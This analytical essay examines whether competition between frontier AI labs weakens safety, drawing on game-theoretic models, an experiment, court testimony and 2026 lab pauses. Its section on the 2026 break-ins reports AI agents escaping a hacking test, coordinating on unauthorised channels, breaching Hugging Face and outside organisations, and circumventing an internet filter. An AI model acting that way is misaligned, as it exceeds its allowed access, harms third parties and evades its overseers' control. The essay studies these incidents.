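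Pacing is also easier when safety progresses faster and firms are more patient. But firms have to start pacing before capability is far above the threshold. Otherwise they race on, because safety would take too long to catch up and the wait would be too dangerous.

Developers in Tan's model ignore the size of the disaster, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's respond to the level of risk, largely because holding back has different effects. If a developer holds back in Tan's model, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses stops adding to it until its rival catches up. The rival may then stop too, since a disaster would also end its profits. Which model fits a developer's own case depends on what its rival would do with the extra time.

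Pacing also depends on how soon each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between a firm's internal progress and the deployment that makes it visible. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 30% a year and the yearly chance of disaster is 14%, pacing is sustainable with delays of up to about 15 months. If the chance is just above 10%, the longest delay that can sustain pacing is three months. A four-month delay, like Anthropic's with its Mythos-level model, could therefore leave pacing sustainable or make it unsustainable, depending on how dangerous the technology is. If the yearly chance of disaster is above the upper limit of 26%, pacing can be sustainable with any delay.

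This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams usually do better knowing less about one another. But their teams choose a safety level once and can use information only to decide how reckless to be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's burst of speed by speeding up themselves, and rivals who expect that response are less likely to speed up in the first place. Frontier labs watch one another for years and change their plans often, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation for most of a race. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit the end better, when a developer might not have time to respond to what it learns.

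### How much of the speed comes from competition

These models show why competitors might go too fast, but not by how much. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs as they progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on research, and the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three labs jointly, it would take 69 months and carry a 6% chance.

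Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is an illustration, not an estimate. The common rule is extreme because it cuts research to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the result by no more than a year, the process would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

To split the excess speed into parts, Gan works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which for small amounts is almost the same as probability. Under the common rule, labs accept a month's delay if it removes 0.25 percentage points of hazard, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab holds out for about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

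- 0.25 points make up for the later profits, as under the common rule.
- 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The other two labs bear the rest.
- 7.5 points make up for the lab's lower chance of winning the commercial prize.

The third part, which Gan calls the contest, makes up 94% of the excess over the common rule. But this share follows largely from how Gan set up the model. Gan required the labs to spend half their computing power on research, found that the first two parts could explain only a small fraction of that, and set the strength of the contest to account for the rest.

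The contest's share of the extra risk is less certain, because it depends on which cause one removes first:

| Order of removal | Risk when racing | After removing the first cause | After removing both | Contest's share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, then uncounted hazard | 75% | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| Uncounted hazard, then contest | 75% | 33% | 6% | 39% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% or 20%, depending on the order, and 44% on average. The model therefore supports the claim that competition for leadership is a large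 cause of excess speed, but it doesn't support any particular share.

Gan also models what happens if only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. This partly supports the frontier labs' reply that they don't set the pace. But an 18-point reduction is still large, so in this model a lab would be wrong to say that its restraint would achieve nothing.

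The number of labs matters as well. With two labs the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries as it made them, because none could get ahead. This resembles OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. But the result requires complete and immediate publication, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the discoveries.

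### Which results survive weaker assumptions

Most of these models assume that developers who take the same precautions are equally dangerous. Under that assumption, the race condition implies that racing could only raise the total risk. The models therefore explain why developers might race when they shouldn't, but they don't test the claim that a careful developer should try to beat a careless one. Tan's saviour premium is the exception, but it takes the developer's opinion of its rival as given.

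The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Tan, and Gan also assume a single prize for the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout and still race when the risk is low, so racing doesn't depend on this assumption. But a smaller prize makes the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, if the prize were a quarter of what was at stake instead of half, and arriving early still counted for as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

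Tan's suicide region depends most on the prize, because the region is widest, relative to the value of AGI, when the loser gets almost nothing. Tan justifies that payoff by assuming that the first AGI would give its owner absolute domination. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that came second but kept its deterrent would have much less reason to deploy a system it thought unsafe.

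The trade-off between safety and speed is simple in all of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety improves at a constant rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's, labs devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety, but Gan also tests a rule that raises this share to 25%. Under that rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, although the labs respond by raising research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which undoes part of the benefit.

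None of these calculations includes Anthropic's argument that researchers learn more about safety by studying the most capable models. If Anthropic is right, slowing the development of those models also slows safety research, and pacing is worth less than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. Fudenberg and Koh set the rate of safety progress in advance, so their results are not evidence against the argument.

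The assumption that everyone knows the risks may be the least realistic. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that put the yearly chance of disaster at 5% would want to race, while one that put it at 20% would prefer that both paced. The more optimistic firm would presumably race whatever the actual risk was, and its rival might then do the same. So even if the risk is high, pacing will last only if both firms believe it is and each believes that the other does.

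The modellers also assume that developers calculate their interests correctly and act on them. Researchers have begun to test this by having people compete in a simulated race for money. But an executive who hates losing, as Musk has said he does, may keep racing at a level of risk that would make the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop.

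## Evidence that competition weakens safety work

The models of AI races all rest on the assumption that speed reduces safety, but nobody has measured that reduction (d in the race condition) at a real AI company. The available evidence comes from an experiment with paid volunteers, the recollections of people who worked at OpenAI, and several accidents that AI companies had to explain in 2026.

These sources contain plenty of evidence that safety work has suffered, but less of it bears on racing, because a company can neglect safety without any rivals. Even in a monopoly, products would bring in money and safety research mostly wouldn't. Managers could also mislead their colleagues or lose track of what their staff are doing. Only harm caused by pressure from rivals belongs in d. Neglect that would happen anyway makes a developer more dangerous at any speed, so it belongs in r_own.

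### Playing for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid strangers to run competing technology companies in an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players.

In each round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also immediately paid 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the opponent chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

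The winner, but not the loser, might also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

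| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so choosing Unsafe is hardly a mistake. They do much worse when the maximum is 60% or 90%. But one Unsafe round is enough to win outright against a player who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, that round carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than their opponents, much as the follower is in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

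Players chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group. The last column shows the risk a winner would face at the group's average rate of choosing Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Risk of a setback at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% |

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. The two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

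Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe about a third of a standard deviation more often than the others. This effect is modest, and the stated risk may not have caused it. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

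### Copying the opponent and falling behind

The opponent's last move predicted players' choices better than the stated risk did. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

This estimate is less certain than it looks. In a more detailed version of the same analysis, the odds were 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that gave each pair its own baseline, that figure fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop may mean that some pairs were more reckless than others to begin with. But copying can also make a pair reckless, so giving each pair its own baseline may hide some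 of the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind made people reckless, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by 34% in one version of the analysis, which was barely significant, and by 27% in another, which was not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. These results are hard to interpret partly because players fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, so those who were behind tended to be the cautious ones.

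The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't directly show how much recklessness competition caused, though the payoffs give some indication. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, a player who was certain of the prize would gain 1.4 units from one more Unsafe round and lose about 11 on average through the added risk. Such a player would have little reason to choose Unsafe, yet people facing a rival chose it 56% of the time. Pressure from the rival is probably the reason, but players who misunderstood the rules and picked at random would choose Unsafe about as often. All the players had passed a comprehension test, which makes misunderstanding less likely, but a group playing for the same money without a rival would have shown whether competition was the cause.

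The game separates some motives that are mixed together in a real company. The 1.4 units are like ordinary profit, which a company would want even if it had no competitors, and the 100 units are the prize for winning the race. The game also rules out poor management, because each company is one person.

In other respects, the players' situation was very different from an AI lab's. They saw every choice their opponent made, whereas OpenAI can't watch Google test a model. They had no regulators, no reputation to protect and no staff to object. The winner's carelessness also hurt no one else, while an AGI catastrophe would harm even the developers who lost the race. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's claim that competitors ignore the size of a shared disaster.

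The experiment can't supply a value for d either. The 33% and 51% risks in the table are high largely because Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum high. The result most likely to apply to companies is that people respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless themselves, which they can do only if they see or at least suspect that carelessness.

### Safety teams and products at OpenAI

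Rosie Campbell worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and Musk's lawyers called her to testify on 7 May 2026. She told the jury that OpenAI used to have two teams working on long-term safety. The Superalignment team studied how to keep AI under human control and in line with human values. Her own team, AGI Readiness, worked on how to prepare the world for AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of it.

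OpenAI dissolved both teams. According to Piedmont Exedra, the company gave their members the chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Business Insider reported in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* that about half of her team left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, had already said in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks were gone.

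Campbell said the company had become less interested in research and more interested in products. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, gave a similar explanation when he left in 2024, writing in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Both described commercial ambition, and neither blamed a rival in these remarks.

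A rival may still have been part of the reason OpenAI built the products. In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that AI development takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied to OpenAI. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Axios reported from the trial that Altman, by contrast, said becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

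How much money OpenAI needed depends on whether it had to keep up with Google. Altman's 2020 message about DeepMind suggests he thought it did. If he was right, racing caused some of OpenAI's turn towards products. If Campbell was right that the mission needed less computing power, OpenAI took on those commercial pressures because it wanted to lead or to make money. Either way, a company can sell products without closing its safety teams, so the need for money explains the change in emphasis better than it explains the closures.

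Musk's testimony supports the commercial explanation. According to Bloomberg Government, he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and, when Savitt asked, that this risk applies to xAI too. If he is right, xAI would be somewhat less safe than a nonprofit even without competitors.

Campbell also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She complained that OpenAI had become less careful, which could be true even if it was still more careful than some of its rivals. The comparison between companies matters for deciding who should win a race, but estimating d requires knowing why OpenAI changed.

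Campbell had made a similar comparison in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. She signed the staff letter asking for him back, although she already had doubts about the company's direction. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Altman returned, two independent directors left, and Campbell worried that their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

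Her choice shows that rivals can also weaken safety without anyone hurrying or cutting a test short. The fear that a worse company would absorb OpenAI's staff was enough to make a safety researcher support a chief executive whom the board had just removed for resisting its oversight.

### A review that Altman said was unnecessary

An internal OpenAI group called the deployment safety board was supposed to review new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman told her the legal department had decided one model didn't need this review. When a lawyer asked whether that was true, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and his account didn't match Altman's. To be safe,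 she made sure the model went through the board.

The reports disagree about which model this was. Peters doesn't name it, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* says the New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director until November 2023, made the same accusation in her own deposition and named GPT-4 Turbo. According to Business Insider's account of her testimony, Altman's false assurance concerned a launch in India.

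The test in India was probably a separate episode. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board. Business Insider also mentions a separate question in court about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 before the safety review. Most likely, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and Altman later told colleagues, wrongly, that GPT-4 Turbo could skip its review.

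It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without one. Murati testified that she sent a model for review, which contradicts Molo if she meant GPT-4 Turbo. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was relying on Molo's account of the facts.

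Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She said he had undermined her in a hard job, and she agreed that he set executives against one another. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023. McCauley spoke of a "culture of lying" and of crises every few months. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a similar incident in the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

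Toner also testified that the problems behind Altman's dismissal "were exacerbated by relationships with investors", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces part of the Business Insider report. Investors want revenue whether or not a rival is close to AGI, although they may want it sooner if one is.

None of these witnesses, as reported, said that Altman wanted to skip a review because a competitor was about to release something, though this may be true. A chief executive who is racing has a reason to misstate legal advice, but so does one who finds reviews a nuisance or wants to please a large customer. We would need to know what release date the review threatened, and why OpenAI had chosen it, to tell these motives apart.

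The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 raises the same problem. Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint was that the board had been left out, and Toner said that ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main worry when it dismissed Altman a year later.

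Poor management at OpenAI may have made the race worse. ChatGPT set off the competition that Anthropic had delayed Claude partly to avoid. OpenAI's management released ChatGPT without consulting the board, which could at least have asked what competitors would do.

### How much a missed review might cost

A skipped review raises the chance of catastrophe only if the model would cause one and the reviewers would have caught the danger. Suppose one in 20 new models would cause a catastrophe if released unchanged, reviewers would catch half of these, and racing leads the company to skip one review in five. Racing then adds half a percentage point of risk per model (5% × 50% × 20%). Over six models it adds about 3 points, the value of d in the earlier examples.

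For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the chance of catastrophe was close to zero with or without a review, so these episodes added almost nothing to d, but they are evidence of the company's habits. A company that treats reviews as optional for harmless models may do the same when a model is dangerous, or it may become stricter as the stakes rise. McCauley also worried about this, testifying that directors increasingly doubted their control over the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

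The calculation also depends on how many of the skipped reviews were due to racing. If a company would skip one review in seven anyway because its management is poor, and racing raises this to one in five, then racing adds about 0.14 points per model instead of 0.5. The rest of the 0.5 points is part of r_own. None of the testimony about OpenAI comes close to supplying these figures.

### Labs pushing one another to speed up

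Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work on product launches and on longer-term AI systems, and left in late 2024. In January 2025 he posted on X that "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time.

Adler thought one lab's good intentions wouldn't help much, because its competitors could "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which put pressure on every lab to go faster. He called this "a really bad equilibrium" and hoped the labs would be candid about the regulations needed to end it. Achiam had objected to Musk's plan in 2018, arguing that speed was unsafe when nobody knew what they were building. Adler thought that by 2025 a lab might see this danger clearly and still feel unable to slow down.

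Adler's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he doesn't identify a test that OpenAI shortened or a launch it rushed in the statements Nolan quotes. Nolan asked him for more detail and did not immediately get a reply. So Adler offers an informed opinion about how the labs affect one another, but no case that others could check.

On the same day, Altman came closer to describing an actual case. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, he called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's schedule, because Altman set that schedule.

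It is weaker evidence that safety suffered. OpenAI could have brought forward models it had already finished testing, or released them with fewer new features. Altman also had an ordinary business reason to hurry, since he could lose customers to DeepSeek's lower prices and the news had alarmed American investors. A company that speeds up to keep its customers isn't necessarily racing to AGI, though its safety staff lose just as much time either way.

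### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and, with no human attacker directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

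OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a very capable internal research model. The models involved were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. OpenAI saw this as a failure of alignment as much as of security, and the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop (2026).

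OpenAI also admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The security research firm IANS was more critical in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), saying that OpenAI had significant gaps in monitoring and governance and missed warnings despite evidence of suspicious behaviour.

In a separate investigation, two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get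 past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

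These explanations concern the models' behaviour, the isolation of the tests and the people who should have been watching. None traces a break-in to haste, but haste could still be an underlying cause. If Anthropic misconfigured a test, somebody may have been rushing to finish it, or may simply have made a mistake. If OpenAI's staff overlooked two months of warnings, they may have been too busy preparing the next model, or nobody may have been responsible for passing the warnings on.

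METR's inquiry examined how the agents behaved and was not designed to establish why OpenAI's staff had been slow to act. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation might take weeks or months, and it would still mostly explain how the models came to act as they did. The company's deadlines would need to be examined separately.

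Three companies had similar accidents within a few months, which might suggest a common cause such as competition. But the companies also use similar methods, and all three were testing models that had become good enough at hacking to escape a badly sealed test. A single developer with no rivals could have had the same kind of accident once its models reached that level. Competition may have brought the companies to that level sooner, with less time to learn how to seal the tests.

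Commercial ambition explains the break-ins less well than it explains the closure of OpenAI's safety teams. The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was for internal research, and no customer was waiting for it, though its successors might have been profitable. Poor management fits the missed warnings best, and OpenAI's admission supports this explanation. OpenAI paused some work afterwards and delayed its next model, which suggests that it could still stop despite competition, at least once the damage was public.

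To find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic rushed, an investigator would need their internal schedules, the number of people assigned to watch the agents, and the messages staff sent when they first saw something odd. The most telling evidence would be that someone proposed stopping the tests and a manager refused because a competitor was close behind.

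## Slowing down while rivals may not

### Promises that depend on the rival

In April 2018, about seven weeks after Musk's farewell meeting, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The terms would vary from case to case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

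Keeping this promise could lower the risk even if the other project were a little less safe than OpenAI. Suppose the two are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 12% if OpenAI wins and 15% if the other project does. Suppose also that racing adds 3 percentage points whoever wins. The total risk is then 16.5% if they race and 15% if OpenAI joins the other project. If the rival's victory instead carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 34% with racing and 50% with joining, so OpenAI should compete. The charter allows this, because such a rival would hardly count as safety-conscious.

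OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and its founders had told one another for years that DeepMind, the most likely candidate in 2018, could not be trusted with AGI. The other project also has to get close first, and by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The commitment suits a race with one obvious leader, but when OpenAI and Anthropic are a few months apart, neither is clearly the one the other should help.

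Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

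A serious argument for the change is that if a lab with no lead pauses, someone less careful may get there first, and the total risk can rise. But by Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing will seldom hold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a short lead also pushes the leader to cut its precautions. Anthropic has therefore allowed itself to continue when the pressure to be careless is greatest.

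In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, took this as a market leader's public statement that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work. Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the other developers would never slow down.

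That may turn out to be right, but a conditional promise can still have value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts because each firm holds back only while it sees the other holding back. Anthropic's statement is weak because no lab can yet reliably see whether its rivals are holding back, and because stating an expectation commits the company to very little.

### When one company stops

Both companies stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. The table lists the main cases. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

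| Company and month | Work it stopped or put off | Length | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident of further safeguards | An agent that got around an internet filter |
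| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Security of its weights, and alignment |

By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. Press Trust of India reported in September that the internet filter triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

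Anthropic delayed for a different reason. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If he is right, Anthropic delayed before anything had gone publicly wrong with the model, which is better evidence of caution than stopping after a break-in. It also did this while the contest was close, which went further than its February policy required.

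The delay covers one stage of one model, but Anthropic is also reassigning staff, which may slow it as much. It has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company can make up a six-week delay by working faster afterwards, but that is harder if the people who would do the work have moved to other jobs.

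Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will see pretraining begin. However, in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something. The prospectus does not show how long the delay would have been if the security work had finished early.

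Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That account is hostile but follows the essay closely on this point.

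Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Index funds had to buy the stock that day and it had been falling the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, it makes it harder to believe that they would have punished the company for a short pause.

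According to the same report, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic has not stopped all work, so the delay probably offsets only a small part of its acceleration.

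### Whether rivals used the time

Rivals kept releasing models during these pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that, according to Press Trust of India, triggered OpenAI's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. But developers do most of a model's training well before its release, so these launches don't show whether rivals gained anything from the pauses.

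Altman and Brockman's essay *People must remain in control of the future* says OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The effect is hard to see in the rankings. By 19 November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored within three points of Anthropic's best model on the Artificial Analysis index, though OpenAI might have been ahead without the pause. How much Anthropic's delay sets it back will depend on what OpenAI and Google train between November and January, and those models are unlikely to be public before 2027.

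Slowing down alone could still be worthwhile if other labs copy it. Amodei calls this hope a "Race to the Top." For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

One lab's example has probably led rivals to adopt less demanding measures. OpenAI, for instance, matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A rival gives up much more by copying a delay, and Altman and Brockman responded to Anthropic's within hours by asking for shared standards, without announcing a new delay of their own. In Gan's model, one of three labs slowing down alone reduced risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. This gives a lab equally good reasons to slow down alone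 and to want a common rule.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He would be right if every developer would delay a dangerous model unprompted, but delaying its own model teaches a company nothing about its rivals' models. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and a company without that knowledge may delay less than it would if it had it.

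### What the staff letter and the essays ask for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with Google's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 names a day later, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

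The signatories wanted the option to slow down to exist in case it became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Even someone who wanted to continue at full speed could support that, which probably helps explain why so many people from competing companies signed. Altman was similarly cautious that week, telling a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adjust.

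On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He added that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Achiam had made much the same objection to Musk in 2018, when he was a junior researcher and nobody knew which technical path would lead to AGI. By 2026 OpenAI had found a path that worked well enough to worry Pachocki. Three days after his post, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

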